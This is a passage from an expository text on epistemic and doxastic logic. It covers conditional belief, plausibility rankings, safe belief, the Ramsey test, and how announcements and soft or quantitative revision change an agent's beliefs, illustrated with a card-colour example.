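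These principles change AGM's Consistency postulate. Suppose the language contains an atom "green" and Ann knows that the card is not green, so her cell has no green world. Every formula is true at all the best green worlds, because there are none, so B_Ann^green ⊥ is true. AGM requires her beliefs to be consistent, since "the card is green" is a consistent sentence. In the earlier treatment of AGM, we avoided this conflict by making it a truth of logic that the card had one of three colours. In a plausibility model, the suppositions that lead to contradiction can instead differ between agents. At b, B_Bob^red ⊥ is true because Bob has seen a blue card, while Ann can suppose "red" without contradiction.

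In *Dynamic Interactive Epistemology* (2002), the economist Oliver Board gives two reasons for replacing the postulate. First, an axiom that refers to logical consistency is circular when the logic is what we are trying to define. Second, no condition on the cells and rankings alone would make the postulate valid. We would have to require a world for every consistent formula, which would make the model depend on the language that describes it. Board's replacement is φ → ¬B^φ ⊥, which guarantees consistent beliefs only when the supposition is true. It is valid because the actual world is always in the agent's cell.

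Even though B_Ann^green ⊥ holds, Ann's beliefs could remain consistent if Bob lied and told her that the card was green. She could learn that he *said* so, which is true and compatible with what she knows. But the model does not give a sensible account of what she would believe if the card really were green.

Knowledge turns out to be definable from conditional belief:

1. Kφ → B^¬φ φ (knowledge survives every supposition)
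2. B^¬φ ¬φ (Success)
3. Kφ → B^¬φ ⊥ (from 1 and 2)
4. ¬Kφ → ¬B^¬φ ⊥ (a supposition compatible with knowledge is safe from contradiction)
5. Kφ ↔ B^¬φ ⊥ (from 3 and 4)

So an agent knows φ exactly when it cannot coherently suppose that φ is false. This is equivalent to believing φ under every supposition, including ¬φ.

### A logic with conditional belief alone

Because of this equivalence, we can drop K from the language and treat it as an abbreviation. Girlando and colleagues give axioms for the resulting logic, most of which translate AGM postulates.

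| Axiom or rule | AGM counterpart |
|---|---|
| (B^φ ψ ∧ B^φ (ψ → χ)) → B^φ χ | Closure |
| B^φ φ | Success |
| If φ ↔ ψ is a theorem, so is B^φ χ ↔ B^ψ χ | Extensionality |
| B^φ ψ → (B^(φ ∧ ψ) χ ↔ B^φ χ) | Follows from Superexpansion, Subexpansion and Consistency |
| ¬B^φ ¬ψ → (B^(φ ∧ ψ) χ ↔ B^φ (ψ → χ)) | Superexpansion and Subexpansion; when φ is a tautology, Inclusion and Vacuity |
| φ → ¬B^φ ⊥ | A weaker form of Consistency |
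| B^φ ψ → B^χ B^φ ψ | None |
| ¬B^φ ψ → B^χ ¬B^φ ψ | None |

There is also a necessitation rule, by which an agent believes every theorem on every supposition.

S5 for knowledge follows from these axioms. For T, suppose the agent knows φ, so B^¬φ ⊥. If φ were false, ¬φ would be a true supposition that leads to contradiction, which the weak form of Consistency rules out. For axiom 4, suppose the agent knows φ. By the introspection axiom, it believes Kφ on every supposition, including ¬Kφ. By Success, it also believes ¬Kφ on that supposition, so ¬Kφ leads it to a contradiction, which means that it knows Kφ. The same argument with Kφ and ¬Kφ exchanged gives axiom 5.

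The last two axioms in the table therefore make knowledge this strong. They give an agent complete insight into how it would revise its beliefs, and not everyone should accept them. Board notes that they also imply Bψ → B^φ Bψ, which he interprets to mean that agents remember their earlier beliefs after learning something new. This assumption is unsuitable for some decision problems, such as one in which an absent-minded driver cannot recall whether he has already passed an exit.

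The axiom that corresponds to Superexpansion and Subexpansion requires any two worlds in a cell to be comparable. Suppose Ann ranks r above b but cannot compare w with either. The best worlds are then r and w, so she believes ¬red → white and thinks it possible that the card is not red. The axiom then implies that she believes white on the supposition ¬red. She does not, because neither w nor b is above the other, so both are best among the ¬red-worlds. Van Benthem and Smets report that many authors nevertheless allow incomparable worlds.

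### From assumptions to rankings

An early account of conditional belief defined belief in terms of knowledge, rather than knowledge as justified true belief. In *Belief as Defeasible Knowledge*, Moses and Shoham (1993) developed the view that belief is knowledge relative to an assumption. Aucher sets out three definitions they give for "the agent believes φ on the assumption ψ", which differ only when the agent knows that ψ is false.

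| Definition | What the agent believes if it knows ¬ψ |
|---|---|
| K(ψ → φ) | Everything |
| K(ψ → φ) ∧ (K¬ψ → Kφ) | Exactly what it knows |
| K(ψ → φ) ∧ ¬K¬ψ | Nothing |

If ψ is a tautology, all three reduce to Kφ. Aucher therefore rejects them as accounts of conviction, because someone who assumes nothing would believe only what they know. The objection is decisive only if plain belief is belief without any assumption. If conviction always rests on some assumption, such as the honesty of Ann's informant, belief and knowledge still differ.

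A ranking provides such assumptions automatically, whereas under Moses and Shoham's definitions someone must choose the assumption each time. In the card model, B_Ann φ is equivalent to K_Ann (red → φ), so Ann's plain beliefs are what she knows on the assumption that the card is red. If she supposes that it is not red, the ranking replaces that assumption with "white", and B_Ann^¬red φ is equivalent to K_Ann (white → φ).

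Lamarre and Shoham (1994), in *Knowledge, Certainty, Belief, and Conditionalisation (Abbreviated Version)*, treated conditional beliefs like default rules of the form "if ψ, then typically φ". Aucher attributes the principle ¬K¬ψ → ¬B^ψ ⊥ to them, and Kφ → B^ψ φ and B^ψ φ → KB^ψ φ to Moses and Shoham. Lamarre and Shoham also kept positive certainty, in the conditional form B^ψ φ → B^ψ K(ψ → φ), and so had to give up axiom 5 for knowledge.

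Without axiom 5, an agent may not know which conditional beliefs it lacks. In the ordered card model, Ann's knowledge leaves all three worlds open at b, but at r it leaves only r open. We can evaluate her conditional beliefs over these open worlds. At b she does not believe blue on the supposition ¬red, because w is better than b. At r she knows that the card is red, so on the supposition ¬red she believes everything, including blue. Since she cannot rule out r when she is at b, she does not know there that she lacks the conditional belief. Lamarre and Shoham therefore weakened the introspection axiom to ¬B^ψ φ → K(¬K¬ψ → ¬B^ψ φ), which makes an exception for worlds where the agent knows that ψ is false.

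*Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part I*, which Friedman and Halpern first presented in 1994, keeps S5 for knowledge and replaces the ranking with a plausibility measure of the kind that Pacuit and Yang later used. An agent believes φ if it knows that φ is more plausible than ¬φ. If the value of a set depends only on its best worlds, believing φ amounts to φ being true in the best worlds. But if the values are ordinary probabilities, the agent believes φ when its probability is above one half, which is only weak belief.

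An agent in this framework can also be unsure which plausibility measure is right. In Friedman and Halpern's example, Alice is unsure whether San Francisco usually stays dry in summer. It typically rains on some of the measures she considers possible, but not on others. A model with a single ranking per cell cannot represent this uncertainty, because Alice would automatically know what she finds typical. Friedman and Halpern show that, under what they regard as the most natural constraints on how plausibility and knowledge interact, belief satisfies KD45, and knowledge and belief together obey Kraus and Lehmann's axioms.

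Board came to the subject from game theory. A player in a game with several moves needs a view about what to do after an opponent's move that she had firmly ruled out, so her present beliefs are not enough to assess her strategy. Stalnaker had modelled such players with plausibility rankings in 1996, but without a formal language or axioms. Board's 2004 journal article provided both. He proved that a version of the axioms in the table above, extended to any finite number of agents, is sound and complete for these models. Adding the usual two principles for common belief preserves completeness.

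Board's proof resembles the one that extracts a ranking from AGM revision. The worlds are maximal consistent sets of formulas. World y is at least as plausible as world z for an agent if both worlds satisfy some formula and y satisfies everything the agent believes on supposing that formula. If the worlds contain all the formulas of the language, there can be ever more plausible worlds without a most plausible one. Board therefore builds a separate finite model for each formula, using only the finitely many formulas relevant to it.

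Girlando and colleagues later supplied a proof method that always ends, either with a proof of the formula or with a finite model where it fails. So the logic is decidable, like Kraus and Lehmann's system.

The logicians Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets reached the same logic from the study of communication. In *Conditional doxastic models* (2006), they proved that their models are equivalent to an epistemic version of AGM theory. In this version, unlike the original, an agent's knowledge rather than logic determines what counts as possible and so limits revision.

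### Safe belief

Safe belief is an attitude between knowledge, which no supposition can overturn, and belief, which a true supposition may overturn. An agent a *safely believes* φ at a world x if φ is true at every world in a's cell that is at least as plausible as x. We write this □_a φ and use the box only for safe belief from now on. Whether a belief is safe depends on which world is actual.

| What Ann believes about the card | Does she know it? | Safe if the card is red? | Safe if it is white? | Safe if it is blue? |
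|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is red, white or blue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is not blue | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| It is red | No | Yes | No | No |
| It is not white | No | Yes | No | No |

In the last row, where the card is blue, Ann's belief that it is not white is true but not safe, because if she supposed, correctly, that the card is not red, she would believe that it is white.

A safe belief is one the agent keeps on every true supposition. Suppose φ is true at all worlds at least as plausible as x, and ψ is true at x. The most plausible ψ-worlds are at least as plausible as x, so φ is true at all of them and the agent believes φ on the supposition ψ. Conversely, suppose φ is false at some world y at least as plausible as x. The supposition that the actual world is x or y is true at x, and y is among the most plausible worlds satisfying it, so the agent does not believe φ on that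 supposition.

This is close to the account of knowledge that the philosophers Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson gave in 1969, as justified true belief that no further truth would defeat. According to Board, Stalnaker used plausibility rankings to make the idea precise, by requiring that the agent would still believe φ on receiving any true information. S5 knowledge in a plausibility model is stronger, because even a false supposition cannot defeat it. (Aucher gives the name "safe belief" to B^¬φ ⊥, which is this stronger attitude.)

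Unlike Lehrer and Paxson's account of knowledge, safe belief does not require justification. If Ann's most plausible world is the actual one, all her beliefs are safe, however she came by them. Lenzen gives the example of a man who is convinced he will win the lottery because a fortune-teller said so, and who does win. His belief is safe in a model that represents only who wins. If the model also represents whether the fortune-teller can see the future, and he wrongly believes she can, a true supposition about her might make him give up his belief that he will win. So whether a lucky guess counts as safe belief depends on how much of the man's reasoning the model represents.

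Ann's safe belief uses the same relation as the ordered card model. Stalnaker's knowledge operator is therefore the same as safe belief, and on finite plausibility models Bφ is equivalent to ¬□¬□φ. Positive certainty holds in the form Bφ → B□φ, so at b Ann believes that her belief in red is safe. Negative introspection fails because at b she does not safely believe red, but she also does not safely believe that she lacks this safe belief. The model contains both S5 knowledge and Stalnaker's knowledge, and belief does not collapse into either, because negative introspection holds for K and positive certainty holds for □.

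Having both operators also simplifies the logic. Van Benthem and Smets use them to define conditional belief: B^ψ φ is equivalent to ¬K¬ψ → ¬K¬(ψ ∧ □(ψ → φ)). This means that if ψ is possible, the cell contains a ψ-world such that φ is true at all ψ-worlds at least as plausible as it. For Ann, this holds with ψ as ¬red and φ as white, because of w, but not with φ as blue.

Board did not find a finite set of axioms for Stalnaker's definition, because translating it directly means listing every formula that might be true and defeat the belief. In *A qualitative theory of dynamic interactive belief revision* (2008), Baltag and Smets avoided this infinite list by taking □ as a basic operator alongside K, and gave a complete set of axioms.

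### The Ramsey test

Conditional belief is related to an old idea about the word "if". In 1929 the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote that two people who argue about "If A, will B?", and are in doubt about A, add A hypothetically to their stock of knowledge and argue on that basis about B. Gärdenfors turned this into a condition on belief sets, known as the Ramsey test:

- φ > ψ is in S if and only if ψ is in S ∗ φ.

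The condition is meant to hold for every belief set S, and belief sets now contain conditionals as well as objective sentences. Gärdenfors showed that AGM revision becomes trivial under these assumptions. We can give a version of his argument using only the three colours. Let S be the belief set of someone who has no opinion about the card's colour.

1. S + (red ∨ white) is compatible with ¬red, so by Vacuity, revising it by ¬red yields white. By the Ramsey test, S + (red ∨ white) contains ¬red > white.
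2. In the same way, S + (red ∨ blue) contains ¬red > blue.
3. Since red entails both disjunctions, S + red contains everything in S + (red ∨ white) and everything in S + (red ∨ blue). So it contains both conditionals.
4. By the Ramsey test, revising S + red by ¬red yields both white and blue, which is a contradiction.
5. But ¬red is consistent, so by Consistency the result should be consistent too.

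Van Benthem and Smets describe two standard solutions, weakening the postulates or dropping the test. Friedman and Halpern thought it necessary to restrict the information an agent can receive to facts about the physical world. Board disagreed, since people often learn about beliefs. For example, a court that hears an expert witness learns what the expert thinks, which may be false.

In Board's logic, supposing φ and then ψ can differ from supposing both together. He warns against the formula B^φ B^ψ χ ↔ B^(φ ∧ ψ) χ, which treats the agent's beliefs about its own conditional beliefs as if they changed along with its beliefs about the world. The axioms above show what would go wrong if we added this formula. If ψ is a tautology, it becomes B^φ Bχ ↔ B^φ χ.

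1. Bχ → B^¬χ Bχ (introspection)
2. B^¬χ Bχ → B^¬χ χ (the added formula, with ¬χ for φ)
3. B^¬χ χ → B^¬χ ⊥ (Success)
4. Bχ → Kχ (from 1, 2 and 3, since B^¬χ ⊥ is equivalent to Kχ)

Adding the formula would make belief collapse into knowledge again. Without it, Ann can suppose that the card is not red while still believing, on that supposition, that she now believes it is red. Her conditional belief is about the present situation, and she is considering the possibility that her present belief is mistaken.

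Introspection also blocks the step in Gärdenfors's argument where one belief set contains another. Someone who believes only that the card is red or white also believes that she does not believe it is red. Someone convinced that it is red does not hold this second belief. If belief sets include beliefs about one's own beliefs, neither set contains the other, and S + red is not what an introspective person would believe after becoming convinced that the card is red. In general, an introspective agent's full belief set is never a proper subset of another consistent, introspective belief set for the same agent.

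In a 2010 reanalysis of the result, summarised by van Benthem and Smets, Baltag and Smets showed that no truth conditions for φ > ψ can satisfy the Ramsey test for all belief sets, including those that represent an agent's future beliefs, if agents know their own beliefs and dispositions to revise and cannot give up what they know. Van Benthem and Smets recommend applying the test only to an agent's actual beliefs about the current situation. The test can hold again for beliefs about the situation *after* a revision, but those require a model in which the revision has taken place.

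## What happens to beliefs when new information arrives?

Ann can suppose that the card is not red without changing her beliefs, but learning that it is not red changes them. We can represent this change by attaching dates to the operators, or by stating a rule that turns the model before the news into the model after it. Dates are enough as long as the news is consistent with what the agent already believes.

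### Information that fits

Let K_now φ and B_now φ mean that an agent knows φ and believes φ, respectively, today, and let K_next φ and B_next φ mean the same for tomorrow. The atoms describe facts that do not change between the two days, such as the colour of the card.

Kraus and Lehmann suggested that an agent keeps a belief until it knows the belief is false. In dated notation, this is B_now φ → (B_next φ ∨ K_next ¬φ). Battigalli and Bonanno (1997), in *The Logic of Belief Persistence*, showed that this principle conflicts with the other axioms. In their counterexample, an agent believes two things and learns that at least one of them is false, but not which. For example, suppose Ann is convinced that a card is red, so she believes that it is not white and that it is not blue. If she learns that it is not red, she knows that it is white or blue, but not which. By Kraus and Lehmann's principle,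 she keeps both ¬white and ¬blue. By the entailment property, she also believes white ∨ blue, so her beliefs are inconsistent.

Battigalli and Bonanno's replacement condition applies to the agent's beliefs as a whole. If tomorrow's knowledge leaves some of the worlds that match today's beliefs possible, those are exactly the worlds that match tomorrow's beliefs. For example, if Ann is convinced that a card is red or white, has no view on which, and learns that it is not white, she then believes that it is red. If the card is blue, this belief is false, even though what she learned is true.

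The condition corresponds to a single axiom, which contains no knowledge operator:

- B_now φ ↔ B_now B_next φ

An agent believes a statement today exactly when it believes today that it will believe that statement tomorrow. To derive the axiom from the condition, let y be any world that matches today's beliefs.

1. Knowledge is true, so if y is the actual world, tomorrow's knowledge does not exclude it. At least one world therefore survives the crossing out, and the condition applies at y.
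2. If B_now φ, then φ is true at all the worlds that match today's beliefs, including those that survive. So B_next φ is true at y. Since y was arbitrary, B_now B_next φ.
3. If B_now B_next φ, then B_next φ is true at y. Since y is itself one of the worlds that match tomorrow's beliefs at y, φ is true there. So B_now φ.

The axiom describes what the agent expects, but it also constrains what actually happens. If the news is compatible with the agent's beliefs, then tomorrow the actual world shares a cell with some world y that the agent considered possible today. The agent has the same beliefs throughout a cell, so its new beliefs are those it would have had at y. Adding the axiom to S5, KD45 and Hintikka's bridge axioms for each date gives a sound and complete logic for models that meet the condition. In these models, whenever the news is compatible with the old beliefs, the new beliefs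 are exactly what follows from the old beliefs and the new knowledge together. This is AGM expansion, with knowledge as the new information.

The condition assumes that agents do not forget. If Bob sees the card and then forgets its colour, his three cells merge into one, so he must have the same beliefs at r, w and b. But the condition requires him to still believe red at r, white at w and blue at b. Battigalli and Bonanno therefore regard the condition as unmotivated without perfect recall, K_now φ → K_next φ, which does not follow from their other axioms. The axiom also relies on knowledge being true. If an agent's "knowledge" could be false, it might be convinced that the card is blue and also that someone will mislead it into thinking the card is red.

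The limits of the approach follow from step 1. At every world that matches its beliefs, the agent learns something compatible with those beliefs, so it always believes that nothing will surprise it. If it is surprised, the new information has ruled out all of those worlds, and neither the condition nor the axiom determines what it should believe instead.

### Deleting worlds

We can handle surprising news with a rule that changes the model. The simplest such rule covers *hard information*, which everyone accepts as certainly true and which permanently eliminates worlds. The standard example is a truthful public announcement. After the announcement of P, written !P, we delete every world where P is false, along with all arrows to and from it. The formula [!P]φ means that if P is true, then φ is true after this deletion.

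The rule works well for knowledge. If Ann learns by hard information that the card is not red, world r disappears and she knows that it is white or blue. The rule can fail for belief, as *Dynamic logic for belief revision* (van Benthem, 2007) showed with a two-world model. In this model, p is true at the actual world x and false at y. The agent's knowledge leaves both worlds open, but its belief relation leads only to y, so it wrongly believes ¬p. Announcing p removes y and, with it, the agent's only belief arrow from x. The agent then believes p, but only because an agent with no belief arrows believes everything, including ¬p and every contradiction.

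The deletion has destroyed seriality, the condition behind axiom D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) states more generally that reflexive, transitive and Euclidean relations keep these properties after any truthful announcement, so S5 knowledge remains S5 knowledge, but a serial relation may stop being serial. A possible remedy is to allow only announcements compatible with what every agent believes. This preserves KD45, but it excludes the cases in which someone has to revise a belief.

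The better remedy is to replace the belief arrows with a ranking of worlds, which gives the agent a fallback when its top-ranked world is deleted. Suppose the agent ranks y above x. Before the announcement, it believes what is true at y. The announcement deletes y, leaving x as the best world, so the agent now believes p and also knows it. In a plausibility model, every non-empty set of worlds in a cell has a best member, so beliefs stay consistent after any true announcement, however many worlds it deletes.

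Beliefs can be consistent without being true. Suppose Ann still considers red (r) most plausible, white (w) second and blue (b) third, and the card is blue. She believes correctly that the card is not white, but this belief is unsafe. If Bob truthfully announces that the card is not red, she gives up that belief and comes to believe that the card is white. Van Benthem and Smets call this misleading with the truth.

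### The law for hard information

What Ann believes after an announcement depends on her conditional beliefs before it. Van Benthem stated the exact connection:

- [!P]B^ψ φ ↔ (P → B^(P ∧ [!P]ψ) [!P]φ)

The left side is about the model after the announcement, and the right side uses only the old ranking. To see that they match, suppose P is true and consider the worlds the agent will check on the supposition ψ.

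1. After the announcement, these are the best ψ-worlds among those that remain.
2. A world remains if P was true there. It is a ψ-world in the new model if [!P]ψ was true there in the old one. The old description of the worlds that remain and satisfy ψ is therefore P ∧ [!P]ψ.
3. Deleting worlds does not reorder the others, so the best of these worlds are the same before and after.
4. φ is true at them in the new model exactly when [!P]φ was true at them in the old one.

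The formulas [!P]ψ and [!P]φ are necessary because an announcement can change the truth of statements about knowledge and belief. It cannot change objective facts, such as the colour of a card, so for objective formulas the law reduces to [!P]B^ψ φ ↔ (P → B^(P∧ψ) φ). If ψ is a tautology, this becomes [!P]Bφ ↔ (P → B^P φ). After learning an objective truth P, the agent therefore believes exactly the objective statements that it already believed on the supposition that P, so the Ramsey test holds for objective statements.

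AGM theory covers only the new plain beliefs, so it places few constraints on a second revision. The law also gives the new conditional beliefs, so we can apply it again after each announcement. For example, suppose Bob announces ¬red and then ¬white. Ann now believes blue on the supposition ¬red ∧ ¬white. By the law, she will believe blue on the supposition ¬white after the first announcement, and she will believe blue after the second.

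Repeating such steps turns any formula with announcements into an equivalent one without them, so the logic of conditional belief remains complete and decidable when we add announcements. In van Benthem's phrase, the "present already contains the epistemic future". This is a strong idealisation, because a model of Ann today then settles how she would respond to every possible sequence of announcements.

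The law for safe belief is simpler because it uses no conditional belief operator: [!P]□φ ↔ (P → □(P → [!P]φ)). If φ is objective, □φ implies the right side, so truthful announcements never remove a safe belief in an objective formula.

### Soft information

Most information is *soft*, meaning that it changes the plausibility of worlds but deletes none of them. Van Benthem gives an example from a card game. If someone smiles, the other players may think it more likely that she has a trump card, but they cannot rule out that she has none. If someone plays the ace of spades, the others know that nobody holds it any more, which is hard information. An agent can later reverse a change made by soft information, but not one made by hard information.

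There are many ways to change a ranking in response to soft information that P. Two of them mark the extremes among the usual proposals:

- **Radical change, ⇑P.** Every P-world moves above every ¬P-world. Within each of the two groups, the order stays the same.
- **Conservative change, ↑P.** Only the best P-worlds move to the top. The order of all other worlds stays the same.

Van Benthem compares radical change to a revolution in which an underclass becomes the upper class, and conservative change to co-opting the underclass's leaders while leaving the rest of society as it was. Conservative change is called natural revision in the literature on repeated revision.

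Suppose Ann hears two reports, first that the card is not red and then that it is not white. Each cell of the table gives her ranking of the worlds, from most to least plausible.

| | Hard information | Radical change | Conservative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | r, w, b | r, w, b | r, w, b |
| After "not red" | w, b | w, b, r | w, r, b |
| After "not white" | b | b, r, w | r, w, b |
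| Ann's final view | She knows it is blue | She believes it is blue | She believes it is red |

Both soft methods, radical and conservative change, lead Ann to believe white after the first report, but only radical change also moves blue above red. When the second report displaces white, she therefore believes blue under radical change, but returns to her original belief in red under conservative change.

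Both methods satisfy the four Darwiche–Pearl postulates, because neither changes the order among P-worlds or among ¬P-worlds, and neither lowers a P-world relative to a ¬P-world. Radical change always satisfies Independence as well, but conservative change can violate it, as natural revision did in the red bird example.

Each method has a drawback. The conservative Ann ends up rejecting the first report, although the two reports are compatible and both are true. The radical Ann keeps both, but only because she let one report reverse her whole view of red and blue. Doing so would be rash if she had strong evidence for red and a poor informant.

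The conservative result also contradicts the claim in van Benthem's paper that, under conservative change, receiving two mutually compatible objective reports one after the other produces the same beliefs as receiving their conjunction. Ann would believe that the card is blue if she received "neither red nor white" as one report, but she believes that it is red after the two separate reports. The claim is correct if the second report is compatible with what the agent believes after the first. Ann's case doesn't meet this condition because she believes after the first report that the card is white. Under radical change, the claim holds for all mutually compatible objective reports.

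Both methods have laws like the one for hard information. For objective formulas they are:

| Method | The agent will believe φ on the supposition ψ if it now believes φ on the supposition … |
|---|---|
| Radical, ⇑P | P ∧ ψ, if its knowledge leaves P ∧ ψ open; otherwise ψ |
| Conservative, ↑P | ψ, if it now believes ¬ψ on the supposition P; otherwise P ∧ ψ |

Let P be "not red" and ψ be "not white". Ann's knowledge leaves "neither red nor white" open, so under radical change she will believe the card is blue on the supposition "not white". Under conservative change, she will believe it is red on that supposition. This is because she now believes "white" on the supposition "not red", so her current belief on the supposition "not white" is kept.

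Van Benthem's version of the radical law leaves out the "otherwise" condition as unnecessary, so the agent believes φ after the change whenever either conditional belief holds. When ψ is a tautology, this would mean that no belief is ever lost. The later chapter by van Benthem and Smets restores the condition.

The laws also help to explain why the AGM postulates do not single out either method. Van Benthem considers an arbitrary operation on rankings and asks what each principle requires of it. Success, the principle that the agent believes p after the change by p, requires only that the best worlds afterwards are p-worlds. A stronger principle, that the agent believes q after the change exactly when it believed q on the supposition p, requires the best worlds afterwards to be precisely the old best p-worlds. Both methods satisfy it. Neither principle constrains the worlds further down the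 ranking, but the radical law does, and van Benthem proved that radical change is the only operation that obeys this law for all atoms p, q and r.

### Events and the priority rule

If every way of taking in soft information needs its own operation and laws, the logic of belief change becomes a list of separate cases. In *A qualitative theory of dynamic interactive belief revision*, Baltag and Smets proposed a single rule instead, and put the differences between methods into the description of the event that brings the information.

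An *event model* describes the new information. It contains a set of possible events, each with a *precondition*, a formula that must be true for the event to occur. It also contains a ranking, for each agent, of the events that the agent cannot tell apart. When Bob says that the card is not red, he may be right or wrong. The model has two events, *right* with precondition ¬red and *wrong* with precondition red. If Ann trusts Bob, she ranks *right* above *wrong*.

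The new model consists of all pairs of a world and an event whose precondition is true there. The atoms keep the truth values that they had at the world. An agent cannot tell two pairs apart if it could tell apart neither the worlds nor the events. It then compares the pairs by the *priority rule*:

- If the agent finds one event strictly more plausible than the other, the pair with that event is more plausible.
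- If it finds the events equally plausible, the order of the pairs is the old order of the worlds.

In Ann's case there are three pairs: (r, *wrong*), (w, *right*) and (b, *right*). Because she trusts Bob, both pairs with *right* rank above the pair with *wrong*. Since w and b are paired with the same event, they keep their old order, with w ahead. The new order is w, b, r, the same as under radical change. If Bob then says that the card is not white, a second event model of the same kind produces the order b, r, w.

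Other descriptions of the event give other results.

| How Ann takes Bob's report "not red" | Her new ranking |
|---|---|
| He cannot be wrong, so *right* is the only event | w, b |
| He is more likely right than wrong | w, b, r |
| He is as likely wrong as right | r, w, b |
| He is more likely wrong than right | r, w, b |

In the last two rows, she keeps believing that the card is red. The rows agree only because she already believed this before the report. If she had believed the card was white, distrust would have led her to believe it was red, whereas indifference would have left her belief unchanged.

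Conservative change can also be modelled this way, with one event whose precondition is "this is one of the most plausible ¬red-worlds" and a less plausible event for all other worlds. Van Benthem and Smets note that the precondition language must be extended to express this, and they concede that the event models are rather abstract. That objection has some force here, because we can hardly describe the event without first consulting Ann's ranking. So the revision method is still a fact about Ann, even though we have written it into the event model.

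Event models add more than notation when an agent is mistaken about what it has observed. In an example of van Benthem's, someone thinks he sees a red card drawn, but the card is orange. The event model contains both draws, and he ranks the red one as more plausible. By the priority rule, he will believe that the card is red, whatever he believed about it beforehand. Event models can also represent events that some agents notice and others do not.

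A complete set of laws exists for the priority rule. The law for safe belief has the simplest form. Suppose event e takes place. Afterwards, the agent safely believes φ if and only if two conditions hold now:

- For every event f that it finds as plausible as e, it safely believes that φ would be true after f.
- For every event f that it finds more plausible than e, it *knows* that φ would be true after f.

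Knowledge appears in the law because a more plausible event moves every world where it could have happened up the agent's plausibility order, even one that the agent had ranked last. So the agent's belief in φ is safe after the update only if φ would hold after that event in every such world in the agent's cell.

This makes the rule a natural extension of AGM revision, which also gives new information precedence over old beliefs, and it has the same weakness. Van Benthem and Smets acknowledge that a single signal for φ can lead an agent to believe φ even if she has received evidence against it all her life. Because a ranking can't represent how much more likely Ann thinks Bob is to be right than wrong, a single statement from him overrides everything in her old ranking even if she finds him only slightly more likely to be right.

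### Telling people what they do not believe

Suppose that, in the original model, Bob tells Ann, "The card is blue, but you do not believe it." His statement, ψ, is blue ∧ ¬B_Ann blue. This is a second-person Moore sentence, named after the philosopher G.E. Moore, who puzzled over the first-person form. It is true only at b. If Ann takes it as hard information, only b remains, and she now knows that the card is blue. She therefore also believes that it is blue, which makes ψ false. She does not believe ψ, and no agent with consistent, introspective beliefs could believe such a sentence about their own beliefs.

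This seems to contradict the principle B^ψ ψ, which holds for every formula. Before Bob speaks, Ann does believe ψ on the supposition ψ. The best ψ-world is b, and ψ is true there because she believes at that point that the card is red. Her conditional belief is about the situation before the announcement, when the card could well be blue without her believing it. Success after the announcement would require her to believe that ψ is true in the situation the announcement has created.

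The law for hard information distinguishes believing ψ on the supposition ψ from believing ψ after its announcement. Here it gives [!ψ]Bψ ↔ (ψ → B^ψ [!ψ]ψ). The right side contains B^ψ [!ψ]ψ rather than B^ψ ψ, which is always true. B^ψ [!ψ]ψ means that, on the supposition ψ, Ann believes ψ would still be true after its announcement. She does not believe this, since the announcement makes ψ false at b.

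Ann learns from Bob that the card is blue and that she did not believe this before he spoke. With dated operators, she can believe exactly that, since B_next (blue ∧ ¬B_now blue) is consistent. The success postulate fails only because the meaning of the undated formula changes with the situation. It also fails under radical change, where moving b to the top again makes Ann believe that the card is blue, so deletion is not the cause.

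In 1962 Hintikka analysed sentences such as "the card is blue and you do not know that it is blue", and remarked that uttering one has the effect of "making what is being said false". Logicians now call a formula *successful* if it stays true whenever someone truthfully announces it, and *self-refuting* if it always becomes false. Objective formulas, which do not mention knowledge or belief, are all successful, so the problem does not arise in AGM theory, which has only objective formulas. Formulas built from atoms and negated atoms with "and", "or" and the knowledge operator K are also successful. But the conjunction of two successful formulas may not be. "The card is blue" and "you do not know that the card is blue" are each successful, but their conjunction is self-refuting.

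Holliday and Icard proved in *Moorean Phenomena in Epistemic Logic* that, for a single introspective agent, resemblance to a Moore sentence is the only source of failure. Every unsuccessful formula in S5 or KD45 can be rewritten to make that resemblance visible. The result does not extend to agents without full introspection or to several agents, for whom some formulas fail in other ways.

Holliday and Icard use a belief relation without a ranking, so they have to treat one natural statement separately: "The card is blue, but you believe that it is not." This is false at every world compatible with the hearer's beliefs, so deleting the worlds where it is false would leave no such world, as in van Benthem's two-world case. They therefore consider only announcements that are true at some world compatible with the hearer's beliefs. A plausibility model needs no such restriction. Ann hears the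 statement, falls back on b, and believes that the card is blue, which makes the statement false. The plausibility model is the more useful of the two, since people usually say such things to correct someone.

### Revision with numbers

We need degrees to say that one informant is slightly more reliable than another. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (Camargo, 2026) examines a system in which each world has a number that measures how implausible it is, with 0 for the most plausible. Any worlds the agent has ruled out have no number. The agent believes φ if φ is true at all worlds numbered 0, and believes it to degree 2, for example, if φ is true at all worlds numbered 2 or less.

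Camargo compares six ways of changing the numbers when an agent learns φ. Hans van Ditmarsch introduced five of them in 2005, and Camargo added ∗0, a numerical version of radical change. After each change, the agent subtracts the same amount from all numbers so that the lowest is again 0. The last two columns show the methods applied to Ann, with r at 0, w at 1 and b at 2.

| Method | Change on learning φ | Ann's belief after "not red" | Ann's belief after "not white" |
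|---|---|---|---|
| ∗1 | Add 1 to every ¬φ-world | Red or white | Red |
| ∗2 | Rule out every ¬φ-world | White | Blue |
| ∗3 | Raise the ¬φ-worlds numbered 0 to 1 | Red or white | Red |
| ∗4 | Give all ¬φ-worlds the same number, one above the highest φ-world | White | Blue |
| ∗5 | Shift the φ-worlds so that the best is at 0, and the ¬φ-worlds so that the best is at 1 | White | Red or blue |
| ∗0 | Add to every ¬φ-world one more than the number of the highest φ-world | White | Blue |

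Camargo tested the six methods against a version of the AGM postulates adapted to agents with beliefs about their own beliefs. The new information must be objective, because no method could satisfy Success for Moore sentences, and the agent must not already be certain that it is false. Inclusion and Vacuity also had to change. Ordinary Vacuity makes agents keep outdated beliefs about their own beliefs, as Fuhrmann's rain example showed. Camargo's version evaluates formulas after the change, so agents can drop these outdated beliefs.

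Methods ∗1 and ∗3 fail Success. As the table shows, Ann still thinks the card may be red after hearing that it is not. The methods can be useful even so, as Camargo agrees. Under ∗1, a second report of "not red" would lead Ann to believe the card is white, so this method suits weak evidence that accumulates. The priority rule cannot represent this kind of gradual response.

The other four methods satisfy all the adapted postulates, but Camargo finds fault with three of them.

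- **∗2.** After learning φ, the agent can never learn ¬φ, because no ¬φ-worlds are left. Camargo thinks that this suits mathematical proof and not information about a changing environment. The objection does not depend on change, however, since people also receive conflicting reports about a card that stays the same.
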